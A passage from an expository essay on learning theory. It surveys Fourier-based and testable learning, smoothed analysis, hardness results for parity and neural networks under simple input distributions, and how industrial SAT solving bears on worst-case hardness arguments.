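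The best-known method for uniform inputs, from *Constant Depth Circuits, Fourier Transform, and Learnability* (Linial, Mansour and Nisan, 1993), learns shallow circuits. These circuits have a fixed number of layers of AND and OR gates. Each gate may take any number of inputs, and the number of gates grows only polynomially with $n$. A DNF formula is a circuit with two layers.

The method describes the target as a combination of parities. Write the two outputs as $+1$ and $-1$, and let $\chi_S(x)$ be $+1$ if the subset $S$ of the input bits contains an even number of ones and $-1$ if it contains an odd number. Every rule $f$ then has exactly one expansion

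$$f(x)=\sum_S \hat f(S)\,\chi_S(x),\qquad \hat f(S)=\Pr[f=\chi_S]-\Pr[f\ne\chi_S],$$

where the probabilities are over uniform inputs. Each coefficient measures how well the rule agrees with one parity, and the squares of all the coefficients add up to 1. For the majority vote of three bits, the coefficient is $1/2$ for each single bit, $-1/2$ for all three together, and zero for everything else.

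It was already known that small shallow circuits can't even roughly approximate the parity of many bits. Their coefficients for large subsets must therefore be tiny. Linial and colleagues proved the stronger fact that these coefficients are tiny even when added together. For a circuit with $M$ gates and $d$ layers,

$$\sum_{|S|>t}\hat f(S)^2\ \le\ 2M\cdot 2^{-t^{1/d}/20}.$$

The proof sets most of the input bits at random. An AND gate with many inputs will then almost certainly receive a zero, and an OR gate with many inputs a one, either of which fixes the gate's output. Repeating this layer by layer reduces the circuit to a rule that involves only parities of a few bits. Linial and colleagues point out that a negative result, that these circuits cannot compute parity, here yields a learning algorithm.

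The algorithm itself is short:

1. Collect labelled samples with uniformly random inputs, and choose a maximum subset size $k$, called the degree.
2. For each subset $S$ of at most $k$ bits, estimate $\hat f(S)$ by averaging $f(x)\chi_S(x)$ over the samples.
3. Treat all other coefficients as zero.
4. To predict the output for a new input, add up the estimated terms and take the sign of the total.

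With 100 bits and degree 3, there are $1+100+4{,}950+161{,}700=166{,}751$ coefficients to estimate, instead of $2^{100}$. The share of wrong predictions is at most the total squared error of the coefficients, including those above degree 3, which are set to zero. With $m$ samples, each estimate has an expected squared error of at most $1/m$, so 17 million samples keep the expected total for the estimated coefficients below 1%. The actual share of wrong predictions is often lower than the bound. For the majority of three bits, degree 1 leaves out a quarter of the total weight, so the bound allows errors on a quarter of the inputs, but the sign is right for all eight.

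Degree 3 may or may not be enough for a particular circuit on 100 bits. The inequality above gives no useful guarantee at that size, because for a two-layer circuit with 100 gates it guarantees an ignored weight below 1% only when $t$ reaches about 82,000. The running time is $n$ to a power of $\log n$, which for large $n$ is less than exponential but more than polynomial.

The method needs uniform inputs because averaging separates the coefficients only if different parities are uncorrelated. Suppose the target is the majority of the first three of five bits, but bits 4 and 5 always copy bit 1. A degree-1 learner then gives all five bits a coefficient of $1/2$. Bit 1 effectively has three votes, while bits 2 and 3 have one each, so the prediction always follows bit 1. If the first three bits are random, the prediction is wrong a quarter of the time. The inequality also depends on uniform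 inputs, because its proof sets bits by fair coin flips. Furst, Jackson and Smith later extended the method to inputs whose bits have unknown and unequal frequencies, but the bits must still be independent.

### Halfspaces with wrong labels

If all the labels are correct, a learner can find a good halfspace efficiently under any input distribution. Wrong labels make the problem much harder. Suppose an adversary chooses which labels to change, and the best halfspace is wrong on a share $\text{opt}$ of the data. The learner must find a program, not necessarily a halfspace, whose error is at most $\text{opt}+\varepsilon$. For example, if the best halfspace is wrong 5% of the time and $\varepsilon$ is 1%, the learner's program may be wrong up to 6% of the time.

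*Agnostically Learning Halfspaces* (Kalai, Klivans and colleagues, 2006) solves this problem for uniform inputs by fitting a polynomial. The learner expands each input into all products of at most $d$ of its coordinates and finds the polynomial $p$ that minimizes the average of $|p(x)-y|$, where $y$ is the label. It then predicts "yes" wherever $p$ exceeds a suitable threshold. Minimizing absolute error gives an adversary less influence than the more familiar least squares. Changing a label from $+1$ to $-1$ changes the absolute error by at most 2, but it changes the squared error by $4p(x)$, which can be very large.

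Unlike the low-degree algorithm, this method fits all the coefficients together. In the example with copied bits, it would fit the majority rule exactly at degree 3. Its guarantee still depends on the input distribution, because low-degree polynomials have to approximate every halfspace well on typical inputs. The approximation is poor near a halfspace's boundary, where the answer switches abruptly from "no" to "yes" but a low-degree polynomial can only change gradually. Under Gaussian inputs, few points lie near any given boundary, so this adds little to the overall error, but an unfavourable distribution can put most of its points there. Kalai and colleagues prove their guarantee for uniform bits, for points spread evenly over a sphere, and for log-concave distributions, a family that includes every Gaussian.

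For uniform inputs, the original analysis bounded the number of steps by a polynomial in $n^{1/\varepsilon^4}$, and later analysis reduced the exponent to roughly $1/\varepsilon^2$. This is polynomial in $n$ for any fixed $\varepsilon$, but not practical. With 100 inputs and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the method would take $100^{100}=10^{200}$ steps, ignoring constants. A much better exponent is unlikely, since it would also give the fastest known method for learning parity from noisy labels.

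Learning takes far less computation if the guarantee is slightly weaker. According to Rubinfeld and Vasilyan, Amit Daniely found a learner in 2015 that runs in time polynomial in both $n$ and $1/\varepsilon$ if its error may be as high as $(1+\mu)\,\text{opt}+\varepsilon$ for some fixed $\mu>0$. If $\mu=0.1$ and the best halfspace is wrong 5% of the time, the learner's error may be up to $5.5\%+\varepsilon$ instead of $5\%+\varepsilon$.

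### Checking the inputs before trusting the result

These guarantees fail if the inputs aren't Gaussian or uniform, and the learner gives no warning. If the labels are clean, this hardly matters, because anyone can measure the program's error on fresh samples and reject the program unless the error is close to zero. With noisy labels, an error of 20% could mean that a fifth of the labels are wrong or that the learner has missed a much better rule. Human behaviour is variable, so it resembles the noisy case.

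Rubinfeld and Vasilyan proposed testable learning, which pairs each learner with a tester that examines the data first. Whatever the distribution, it must be unlikely that the tester accepts and the learner then misses its error target. If the assumption about the inputs is true, the tester must also be likely to accept, which rules out a tester that rejects everything.

Checking whether inputs are uniform takes about $2^{n/2}$ samples, or $10^{15}$ for 100 bits, and no finite number is enough to check whether they are Gaussian. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan instead compare only the inputs' low-order moments, which are averages of products of a few coordinates, with those of the assumed distribution. If we write 100 bits as $+1$ and $-1$, there are 166,750 products of up to three different bits, and under uniform inputs each should average about zero. If one bit copied another, the inputs would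 fail the test because the product of the two would always be 1.

A distribution can pass this test without being uniform. If the last of 100 bits is always the parity of the other 99, only half of all strings can occur, but every product of fewer than 100 bits still averages zero. The learner's guarantee still holds, because Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that low-degree polynomials approximate halfspaces well whenever enough low-order moments match those of the uniform distribution. Their tester and learner together take about $n^{1/\varepsilon^4}$ steps for halfspaces. Later work reduced this to about $n^{1/\varepsilon^2}$, which matches the best learner without a test.

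The test isn't always so fast. For noisy convex regions under Gaussian inputs, the learner in the table takes about $n^{\sqrt n/\varepsilon^4}$ steps, but Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that any tester-learner pair needs a number of steps exponential in $n$. An assumption can therefore speed up learning even when checking it would take more time than it saves.

Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, generalize the idea of testing only what matters. For a chosen class $\mathcal F$ of yes-or-no tests, they measure the distance between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ as

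$$\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\left|\Pr_P[f(x)=1]-\Pr_Q[f(x)=1]\right|.$$

If $\mathcal F$ contains every possible test, detecting a difference from uniform takes exponentially many samples. If $\mathcal F$ contains only circuits up to some fixed polynomial size, polynomially many samples are enough, though the computation may still be slow.

Other recent work also tests the noise. Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2026), in *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise*, assume that each label is wrong with a probability below one half that can vary by input. When the inputs are Gaussian, the exponent of their running time grows only as a power of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ when an adversary chooses which labels are wrong. Their tester accepts when both the Gaussian assumption and the noise assumption hold. *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing*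 (2026) describes such algorithms as "self-certifying" and recommends them well beyond learning. Researchers have already used the idea to estimate the number of triangles in a network.

A tester for uniform or Gaussian inputs would reject photographs almost at once, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. It would reject text too, since the letter after a "q" is usually a "u". But rejection only means that this guarantee doesn't apply, and it isn't evidence that the data are hard to learn from.

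### Perturbing the worst case

Assuming one exact distribution also encourages algorithms that fit an overly specific model of the data and break when the model is slightly wrong, as Roughgarden (2009) explains in the lecture notes *Smoothed Analysis*. Smoothed analysis is a compromise between assuming one distribution and allowing all of them. Spielman and Teng (2001) introduced it in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms* to explain why the simplex algorithm is usually fast in practice, even though contrived problems can make it take exponentially many steps. The simplex algorithm solves linear programs, such as finding the cheapest diet that meets a list of nutritional requirements.

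In smoothed analysis, an adversary chooses the input $x$, and then a small amount of random noise changes it. If $T$ is the running time, $g$ is Gaussian noise and $\sigma$ is its size, the smoothed running time is

$$\max_x\ \mathbb E_g\left[T(x+\sigma g)\right].$$

When $\sigma=0$, the smoothed running time is the worst-case running time, and as $\sigma$ grows it approaches an average over random inputs. Spielman and Teng proved that a version of the simplex algorithm has a smoothed running time polynomial in the size of the problem and $1/\sigma$. The inputs that make the algorithm slow are so isolated that a slight random change almost always removes the difficulty.

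Some bad inputs are surrounded by other bad inputs. For example, simple Quicksort is slow on sorted lists, and a sorted list stays sorted if the noise is smaller than the gaps between the numbers.

Smoothing can also defeat an adversary who adapts to the learner, as Gold's does. Suppose a learner has to predict whether each new number between 0 and 1 lies above or below a hidden threshold. The adversary can always choose the midpoint of the range where the threshold might still be, and declare the prediction wrong. After 20 rounds the range is a millionth wide, but the adversary can still hit its midpoint. If random noise shifts each number by about 0.01, the adversary almost always misses a range that narrow. Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty apply smoothed analysis to learning problems of this kind, and note that people often interpret the worst-case theory as an impossibility result.

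*Learning and Smoothed Analysis* (Kalai, Samorodnitsky and Teng, 2009) gives an efficient algorithm for learning DNF formulas from random samples, whereas earlier efficient learners had to choose inputs and ask for their labels. In the paper's model, the input bits are independent. An adversary chooses how often each bit is 1, and a small random perturbation then shifts these frequencies.

Learning can be easier when the input bits are slightly biased than when they are exactly uniform. Suppose the target is the parity of three out of 100 bits. If all the bits are fair, no single bit or pair of bits correlates with the output, so a learner looking for correlations has to go through the 161,700 triples. If instead each bit is a one only 40% of the time, the output is 1 in 52% of cases when a relevant bit is a one, and in 48% when it is a zero. An irrelevant bit makes no difference, so the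 learner can check the 100 bits one at a time. The difference shrinks fivefold with every extra bit in the parity, so this method fails for parities of many bits.

Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024), in *Smoothed Analysis for Learning Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension*, leave the data alone and perturb the standard of comparison. Their learner only has to match the best rule that still works when random noise $z$ shifts its inputs:

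$$\text{opt}_\sigma=\inf_f\ \mathbb E_z\left[\Pr_{(x,y)}\left[f(x+\sigma z)\ne y\right]\right].$$

The inputs only need to have rare extreme values, and no longer have to be Gaussian or even independent. Extreme values are also rare in many distributions that theorists use in hardness proofs. The rules must depend on only a few directions in the input space, and their boundaries can't be too intricate. Halfspaces meet both conditions, and the running time for learning them is similar to the best known for Gaussian inputs.

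The smoothed standard does not require a learner to find fragile rules. For example, one such rule rounds 100 numbers to 0 or 1 and outputs the parity of the results. Noise with $\sigma=0.25$ changes each rounded bit about 2.3% of the time, so the rule is wrong in about 49.5% of cases, hardly better than a coin flip. A learner can therefore meet the standard on such data without finding the parity. The labels in Hirahara's encrypted committees are also parities of many bits, so the same is true there. For human data, the result would be informative only if some rule predicted behaviour well and tolerated small changes in its inputs.

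### Piecing together simple distributions

Another approach starts with a learner for uniform inputs and extends it to distributions made of uniform pieces. In the 2023 paper by Blanc and colleagues, a decision tree splits the inputs into pieces according to the values of at most $d$ bits, one bit at a time. Within each piece, the remaining bits are uniform. The depth $d$ measures how complicated the distribution is. Depth 0 allows only the uniform distribution, and depth $n$, where $n$ is the number of input bits, allows any distribution.

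Their method first works out the tree and then runs the original learner separately on each piece. For most distributions, it has to request samples in which certain bits have specified values. That is a strong assumption, because such samples may be extremely rare. The 2025 paper by Blanc and colleagues needs only ordinary random samples, although it proves that these aren't enough to work out the tree. The new method skips that step:

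1. Consider the possible trees of depth $d$, and use each one to divide the training samples into groups.
2. Run the original learner on every group.
3. Keep the tree and programs that together make the fewest errors on a separate set of samples.

The chosen tree may not describe the distribution correctly, but that doesn't matter if the predictions are good. An efficient search avoids listing all the trees and takes about $n^{d}$ steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent. The pieces can also come from any family of distributions that the original learner handles, such as those with independent bits, rather than only from uniform ones. If the original learner tolerates wrong labels, so does the new one.

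Both papers acknowledge that the features of real data are correlated, and even in a simple model of an image this can make the guarantee useless. Suppose an image is a row of 1,000 black or white pixels, each of which has the same colour as its left neighbour 95% of the time. To make the remaining pixels independent, a tree has to query roughly every other one, so $d$ is about 500 and the bound is around $1{,}000^{500}=10^{1500}$ steps. A learner that exploited the similarity between neighbours might need far fewer, but the theorem's bound depends on the distribution only through the number of queries needed to remove the correlations.

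## Does hardness survive when the inputs are simple?

Parity is the standard example of a target that can be hard to learn even when the inputs are fair coin flips. The correct label depends on whether a secret subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. Gaussian elimination finds the subset if every label is correct, but nobody knows an efficient method if some labels are wrong.

### Parity with wrong labels

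Gaussian elimination adds equations together, so errors in the labels accumulate. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong, at random. A sum of $k$ labels is right if an even number of them are wrong, which has probability $(1+0.8^k)/2$. That is 82% for two labels but only 50.6% for twenty. With 300 input bits, elimination adds up far more than twenty equations, so the labels in its final equations are almost pure noise.

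The samples still contain the answer. The right subset disagrees with about 10% of the labels and every other subset with about half, so a learner that could try every subset would need only about a thousand samples, but there are too many subsets to try. Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman found a faster method in 2000, but it still takes roughly $2^{n/\log n}$ steps. Cryptographers have based encryption schemes on the belief that no efficient method exists, though nobody has proved that it follows from P ≠ NP.

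### Learners that use only averages

Parity is provably hard for statistical-query learners even if all the labels are correct, and the proof needs no unproved assumption. These learners, a large group that Michael Kearns defined in the 1990s, never receive individual samples. Instead, a learner chooses a function $\varphi(x,y)$ with values between $-1$ and $1$, and receives the average of $\varphi$ over $D$ with an error of at most $\tau$. For example, it can estimate how often the first bit and the label are both 1. In practice, about $1/\tau^2$ samples are enough to estimate such an average.

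The low-degree algorithm for shallow circuits is a statistical-query learner because it estimates each coefficient by averaging over the samples, while Gaussian elimination is not one because it combines particular samples.

Kearns was looking for learners that tolerate wrong labels. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, every correlation with the label shrinks to 0.8 times its original value. A statistical-query learner uses only averages over the data, so it can handle this noise by measuring them a little more precisely. An efficient statistical-query learner for parity would therefore also solve noisy parity.

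A counting argument shows that no such learner exists. With labels written as $+1$ and $-1$, any query has the form $\varphi(x,y)=a(x)+b(x)\,y$. If the target is the parity $\chi_S$, the average is

$$\mathbb E[a(x)]+\mathbb E[b(x)\chi_S(x)].$$

Only the second term depends on the secret subset $S$. Under uniform inputs, different parities are uncorrelated, so the squares of these terms sum to at most 1 over all subsets. Fewer than $1/\tau^2$ subsets can therefore have a term larger than $\tau$. For the others, $\mathbb E[a(x)]$ is an acceptable answer, and it contains no information about $S$.

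With 100 input bits and $\tau$ equal to one-millionth, each query rules out at most $10^{12}$ of the roughly $10^{30}$ subsets. After a billion queries, the learner has ruled out less than a billionth of them.

### Why gradient training fails on parity

Neural networks usually learn by a method close to this. A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and, in the common ReLU design, outputs the total or zero, whichever is larger. A hidden layer is a set of neurons whose outputs feed into later neurons. Training repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the average error fastest. The gradient gives this direction, and each component of the gradient is an average over the data, so each counts as a statistical query.

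In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained networks with one hidden layer on random parities. The networks were large enough to represent every parity of their inputs, but their accuracy fell as the number of input bits $d$ grew. At around 30 bits, it was no better than chance after a reasonable training time.

To explain this, they measured how much the gradient depends on which target produced the labels. If $\mathcal H$ is a set of uncorrelated targets, the variance of the gradient across $\mathcal H$ is at most

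$$\frac{G^2}{|\mathcal H|},$$

where $G$ measures how strongly the network's output reacts to changes in its weights. For parities $|\mathcal H|=2^d$. With 30 bits, the part of the gradient that depends on the secret subset is typically at most $G/32{,}768$, and detecting a signal that small in an average takes around a billion samples. With 100 bits it is about $10^{-15}\,G$, far below the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic. The bound holds for any architecture, so a bigger network doesn't help.

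This does not prove that gradient training can never learn parity. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual method, computes gradients from a few samples at a time, and *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the right algorithm can reconstruct the parity from gradients at individual random inputs. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) states that a sufficiently contrived network can even be made to carry out Gaussian elimination while it trains.

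The counting argument applies to a secret subset of the bits, so it does not explain why standard networks also fail on a single known subset, as in the parity of all the bits. Shoshani and Shamir also address this gap, which matters for arguments about human behaviour. They prove that for *any* fixed parity over enough bits, a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, ordinary random starting weights and slightly noisy gradient steps needs a number of steps exponential in the size of the subset. They note that a result about one fixed target has to restrict the learner in this way, since an unrestricted learner could simply print the target. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues mention that an LSTM, a network that reads its input one symbol at a time, can learn the parity of all the bits, so the restriction makes a difference here.

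Training can fail without getting stuck in a false optimum. In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) study a simplified relative of neural networks that can also represent parity. They prove that, among solutions with the smallest possible weights, every local optimum is a global one. But the error surface around a half-learned parity of $n$ bits is so flat that moving a small distance $d$ reduces the error only in proportion to $d^k$, where $k$ is at least $n/2$. For 100 bits, moving a distance of 0.1 reduces the error by roughly $10^{-50}$.

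### Simple inputs with a difficult target

Inputs in practice are usually lists of numbers rather than random bits. In *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks*, Shamir (2016) argues that natural assumptions about such inputs are not enough on their own to make gradient training succeed, and neither are natural assumptions about the target.

For inputs, Shamir considers targets that rise and fall in regular waves along one hidden direction, such as

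$$f(x)=\cos(2\pi\langle w^*,x\rangle).$$

Here $\langle w^*,x\rangle$ is the sum of the inputs weighted by the hidden vector $w^*$. The waves run in the direction of $w^*$, whose length $r$ is the number of waves per unit of distance. The inputs are Gaussian.

Suppose a learner tries to match this target with a cosine that has the right number of waves but the wrong direction. For $r=3$, if the direction is 10 degrees off, the correlation between the two cosines is less than half a percent of what it is for a perfect match. At 20 degrees, it is less than a billionth. With 100 inputs, the chance that a random direction lies within 20 degrees of the right one or its opposite is below one in $10^{46}$. So a learner that starts with a random direction almost certainly starts where small changes of direction make no detectable difference to the error. Shamir's two-dimensional picture of this error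 is nearly flat except around three points, a peak at zero and the two correct answers.

The general theorem covers every periodic wave with bounded values and modest regularity, and every mixture of sufficiently smooth input distributions, including mixtures of Gaussians. It holds for any kind of network the learner trains. For Gaussian mixtures, the variance of the gradient across hidden directions is exponentially small in the smaller of $d$ and $r^2$. If each gradient also contains an error smaller than a computer's rounding error, then with high probability the learner returns the same program whatever the hidden direction is, unless it takes exponentially many steps. This part of the argument needs no assumption from complexity theory. *On the Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (2017) independently reached a similar conclusion for small networks with smooth neurons.

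A target is not hard to learn just because it depends on one hidden direction. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) proves that gradient training on Gaussian inputs learns typical targets that depend on a few hidden directions, with a number of samples roughly proportional to the input dimension $d$. The cosine is hard for gradient methods because its waves become finer as $d$ grows.

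The cosine also behaves much like parity when the learner is not limited to gradients. Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021), in *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons*, found a polynomial-time method that learns the cosine from only $d+1$ samples if the labels are almost exact. A cosine value doesn't reveal how many whole waves lie between the input and the origin. The method recovers these whole numbers with a well-known algorithm for lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and then solves linear equations. But if each label may be off by a small amount that shrinks only polynomially as $d$ grows, no efficient learner succeeds, assuming, as much of modern cryptography does, that certain lattice problems are hard for quantum computers.

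### Simple targets with difficult inputs

The other half of Shamir's paper fixes the target and lets the inputs vary. The target is a small network that sums the outputs of several ReLU neurons and caps the total at 1. Its weights can be ordinary, as long as no neuron's weights are a linear combination of the others'.

The theorem must again exclude learners that simply output the target, so Shamir restricts it to linearly invariant learners, whose predictions stay the same when all the inputs are rotated or stretched in the same way. Gradient descent has this property if the data are first rescaled to vary equally in all directions, a common preparation step.

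For such learners, an easy-looking target can stand in for a hard one. In one dimension, suppose the easy target multiplies its input by 2 and the hard one multiplies it by 6. The hard target gives 30 on the input 5, and the easy target gives 30 on the input 15, so tripling every input turns one task into the other. With more dimensions, a suitable stretch turns any target of this kind into any other. Carrying out the stretch requires knowing the hard target, but a linearly invariant learner would make the same predictions with or without it. If the learner learned the easy target on every input distribution, it would learn all the hard ones too.

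A random logical formula with many more conditions than variables almost certainly has no solution. The proof that the hard targets are hard to learn depends on the assumption that no efficient algorithm can reliably tell such formulas from solvable ones, even when the number of conditions is a large power of the number of variables.

Daniely and Vardi (2020), in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights*, make the same kind of assumption but drop the restriction to linearly invariant learners. They draw the network's weights at random, for instance from a bell curve, and show that no efficient learner succeeds for most weights on every input distribution.

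The proof converts a hard target into one that looks like a typical random target. Suppose the hard target has a secret weight $s$, which is either $+1$ or $-1$. The reduction draws a number $z$ from the bell curve and divides the input by it. To give the same output, the weight must then be $sz$. For example, if $s=-1$, the input is 3 and $z=0.5$, then the new input is 6, the new weight is $-0.5$, and the product is still $-3$. Since the bell curve is symmetric, $sz$ has the same distribution whether $s$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The reduction can thus produce samples from a typical random network without access to $s$, and an efficient learner for typical networks would solve the hard problem.

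So no property shared by at least 90% of these random networks can make them efficiently learnable on every input distribution. The result extends to simple convolutional networks with random weights, which affects Guerzhoy's example of a good inductive bias. This means that even if the target is such a network, a learner can fail unless the inputs are also favourable.

In this proof, an adversary picks the input distribution after seeing the random weights, so the theorem doesn't apply to photographs or any other source whose inputs are already fixed.

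### Small networks on Gaussian inputs

Combining simple inputs with small networks makes some targets learnable, but not all. The table collects results from four papers: *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs* (Zheng, 2026), a preprint from this month; *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024); *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022); and *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (Daniely, Srebro and Vardi, 2023). Weights are "non-degenerate" if no neuron in the layer nearly duplicates a combination of the others.

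| Target network, Gaussian inputs | Result | Assumption | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, positive output weights | learnable in polynomial time | none about hardness | Zheng |
| One hidden layer, non-degenerate weights | learnable in polynomial time | none about hardness | Daniely and colleagues |
| One hidden layer, any weights | hard for every efficient learner | standard cryptographic assumptions | *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* |
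| Two hidden layers | hard for statistical-query learners | none | Chen and colleagues |
| Two hidden layers | hard for every efficient learner | learning with rounding is hard | Chen and colleagues |
| Two hidden layers and a ReLU output, weights slightly perturbed | hard for every efficient learner | local pseudorandom generators exist | Daniely and colleagues |

The sign of the output weights matters because neurons with opposite signs can cancel each other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that lower bounds for gradient-like learners of one-hidden-layer networks use this cancellation to hide parity-like patterns. This construction is not possible when all the output weights are positive.

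Chen and colleagues transfer hard problems about bits to Gaussian inputs, improving a method of Daniely and Vardi:

1. Take a labelled string of uniformly random bits, such as 101.
2. Give each bit a random size from the bell curve, and make it positive for a 1 and negative for a 0. The result, say $(0.7, -1.2, 0.3)$, is an ordinary Gaussian input.
3. Keep the old label, unless one of the numbers is very close to zero. In that case, reduce the label towards zero.

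A network's output can't jump from one answer to another at zero, so the last step changes the labels to values that a small network could have produced. A learner for such networks would then also learn the original rule about bits. Using parity as that rule gives the statistical-query bound. The bound on all efficient learners uses a rule that multiplies the inputs by secret numbers, takes the remainder after division by a fixed number, and rounds it. Cryptographers call the problem of learning this rule "learning with rounding", and several encryption schemes designed to resist quantum computers depend on its difficulty.

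Letting the learner choose its own inputs helps greatly with finite-state machines, but it doesn't always make learning easy. Chen and colleagues prove, under other standard cryptographic assumptions, that some networks with a fixed number of layers stay hard to learn even then. These networks all grow with the number of input variables. Learning a small network whose neurons have no constant terms is fixed-parameter tractable, with the network's size and the allowed error as the parameters.

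Daniely and colleagues' result is the strongest challenge to the hope that realistic data will rule out all the bad cases, because it restricts both the inputs and the targets. They keep the inputs Gaussian and apply smoothed analysis to the network's weights. Perturbing the weights makes learning efficient for networks with one hidden layer, but learning remains hard for the deeper network in the table if there are generators that stretch a short random string into a much longer random-looking one by applying a fixed rule to a few bits at a time. However, an adversary's network with a little noise added is still quite different from a network that arose naturally.

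Even a single halfspace is hard to learn under Gaussian inputs if an adversary may change some labels. Proofs from 2020 show that for a statistical-query learner to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best halfspace's error, the work required is $n$ to a power that grows with $1/\varepsilon$. No such learner can therefore do much better than the slow polynomial method described earlier. In 2023, researchers proved similar limits for all efficient learners, assuming lattice problems are hard enough.

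### Would human behaviour contain such targets?

Critics of the Ingenia theorem can't refute a hardness claim just by observing that photographs, sentences or social situations are highly structured. That restricts the inputs, and the correct responses could still follow a hard rule. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues built an example with pictures. Each input is a set of $k$ small images, each showing one straight line, and the label depends on whether an odd number of the lines slope downwards. A network trained only on these labels learned more and more slowly as $k$ grew, until it made no visible progress. When they also told the network which way each line sloped, training was much faster, although the images were the same. (Later work studies more generally which targets a network can learn in steps.)

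A defender of the theorem could also use these results to build a better argument. Hirahara's hard cases need contrived inputs and a tight limit on the length of the returned program. The proofs about Gaussian inputs need neither, and they let the learner return any efficient program. But they usually either assume something stronger than the hardness of NP or apply only to learners that use averages.

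But each proof still concerns a family of targets. It shows that any given learner fails on some member of the family, or probably fails on a randomly chosen one. To apply such a proof to people, one would have to show that engineers' uncertainty about human behaviour includes a comparable family. Showing that people sometimes compute parities is not enough, because a learner can have a suitable inductive bias for a known rule, such as checking whether a column of figures adds up to an odd number. The hard case would be a response that depends jointly on a hundred details of a situation, when no smaller group of details gives any clue about which hundred matter.

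Fine waves, like parities, are very sensitive to small changes in their inputs. In the cosine example with $r=3$, if random noise of size 0.25 shifts each input, the average output shrinks by a factor of more than 60,000. Much of what people say would not change if a word in the question were misspelt or the tone of voice were slightly different. Adding "not" to a question can reverse the answer, but readers know where to look for such words. It is therefore doubtful that the hard families describe human behaviour as a whole, though they could still describe some parts of it.

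Shamir concludes that any explanation of why gradient training works must combine assumptions about both the inputs and the targets. Furman and colleagues likewise infer that deep learning must exploit some property that practical targets have and worst-case targets lack. To argue that human behaviour is learnable, a critic therefore has to identify structure in how people respond as well as in the situations they face.

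## What does industrial SAT solving show about worst-case results?

Guerzhoy objected that reading the Ingenia theorem as a result about human data is like calling a particular formula hard because SAT is NP-complete. SAT is a good case for testing this comparison because engineers have run SAT solvers on practical formulas for decades.

### Formulas, clauses and circuits

Satisfiability (SAT) is the problem of deciding whether the variables in a formula can each be set to true or false so that every clause is satisfied. A clause is a list of conditions of which at least one must hold, such as "$p$ is true or $q$ is false". SAT is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard and also belongs to NP. It belongs to NP because anyone can check a proposed assignment in one pass through the clauses.

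SAT is NP-hard because clauses can describe circuits. An AND gate with inputs $a$ and $b$ and output $c$ takes three clauses,

$$(\lnot a\lor\lnot b\lor c),\quad(a\lor\lnot c),\quad(b\lor\lnot c),$$

where $\lnot$ means "not" and $\lor$ means "or". We can turn any polynomial-time program that checks solutions into a circuit of polynomial size, and the circuit into clauses. The same translation makes SAT useful in industry. A chip designer can write a formula whose satisfying assignments are exactly the inputs on which a design goes wrong. If the formula has no satisfying assignment, the design is free of that bug.

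### Learning from a conflict

Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), a method from the mid-1990s. Suppose a formula describes which of five software packages to install:

$$(p\lor q)\land(\lnot p\lor\lnot r\lor s)\land(\lnot p\lor\lnot r\lor t)\land(\lnot s\lor\lnot t).$$

At least one of $p$ and $q$ is necessary, $p$ and $r$ together need both $s$ and $t$, and $s$ and $t$ are incompatible. A solver might proceed like this:

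1. Guess that $p$ is true, and then that $q$ is true. Neither guess forces any other value.
2. Guess that $r$ is true. The second clause now forces $s$ to be true and the third forces $t$ to be true. Filling in forced values like this is called unit propagation.
3. The fourth clause is now false. The values of $s$ and $t$ came from the second and third clauses, and combining those with the fourth gives $(\lnot p\lor\lnot r)$.
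4. Add this new clause to the formula for good.
5. Return to the guess about $p$ and drop the guess about $q$, which had nothing to do with the conflict. The new clause forces $r$ to be false.
6. Guess that $s$ is false. Every clause now holds, whatever the values of $q$ and $t$.

Without the new clause, a solver could reach the same conflict again with $q$ false. With 20 irrelevant guesses between $p$ and $r$, it could reach the conflict up to $2^{20}$ times, about a million.

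Step 3 combines clauses by resolution, which derives $(w\lor u)$ from $(v\lor w)$ and $(\lnot v\lor u)$. If a formula has no satisfying assignment, the learned clauses eventually lead to a contradiction and so amount to a resolution proof. Mull, Fremont and Seshia (2016) explain in *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* that the length of the shortest such proof therefore gives a lower bound on the solver's running time, however cleverly the solver guesses.

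### What solvers manage

*On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas* (Li, Chung and colleagues, 2021) reports that CDCL solvers easily solve industrial formulas with tens of millions of variables and clauses. Searching through all assignments would be infeasible even for a few hundred variables.

An annual competition tracks the progress of these solvers. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the main-track winner solved 327 of 400 formulas, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per formula. The best parallel solver solved 337 with a limit of 1,000 seconds per formula. Some formulas were so large that solvers ran out of memory while reading them.

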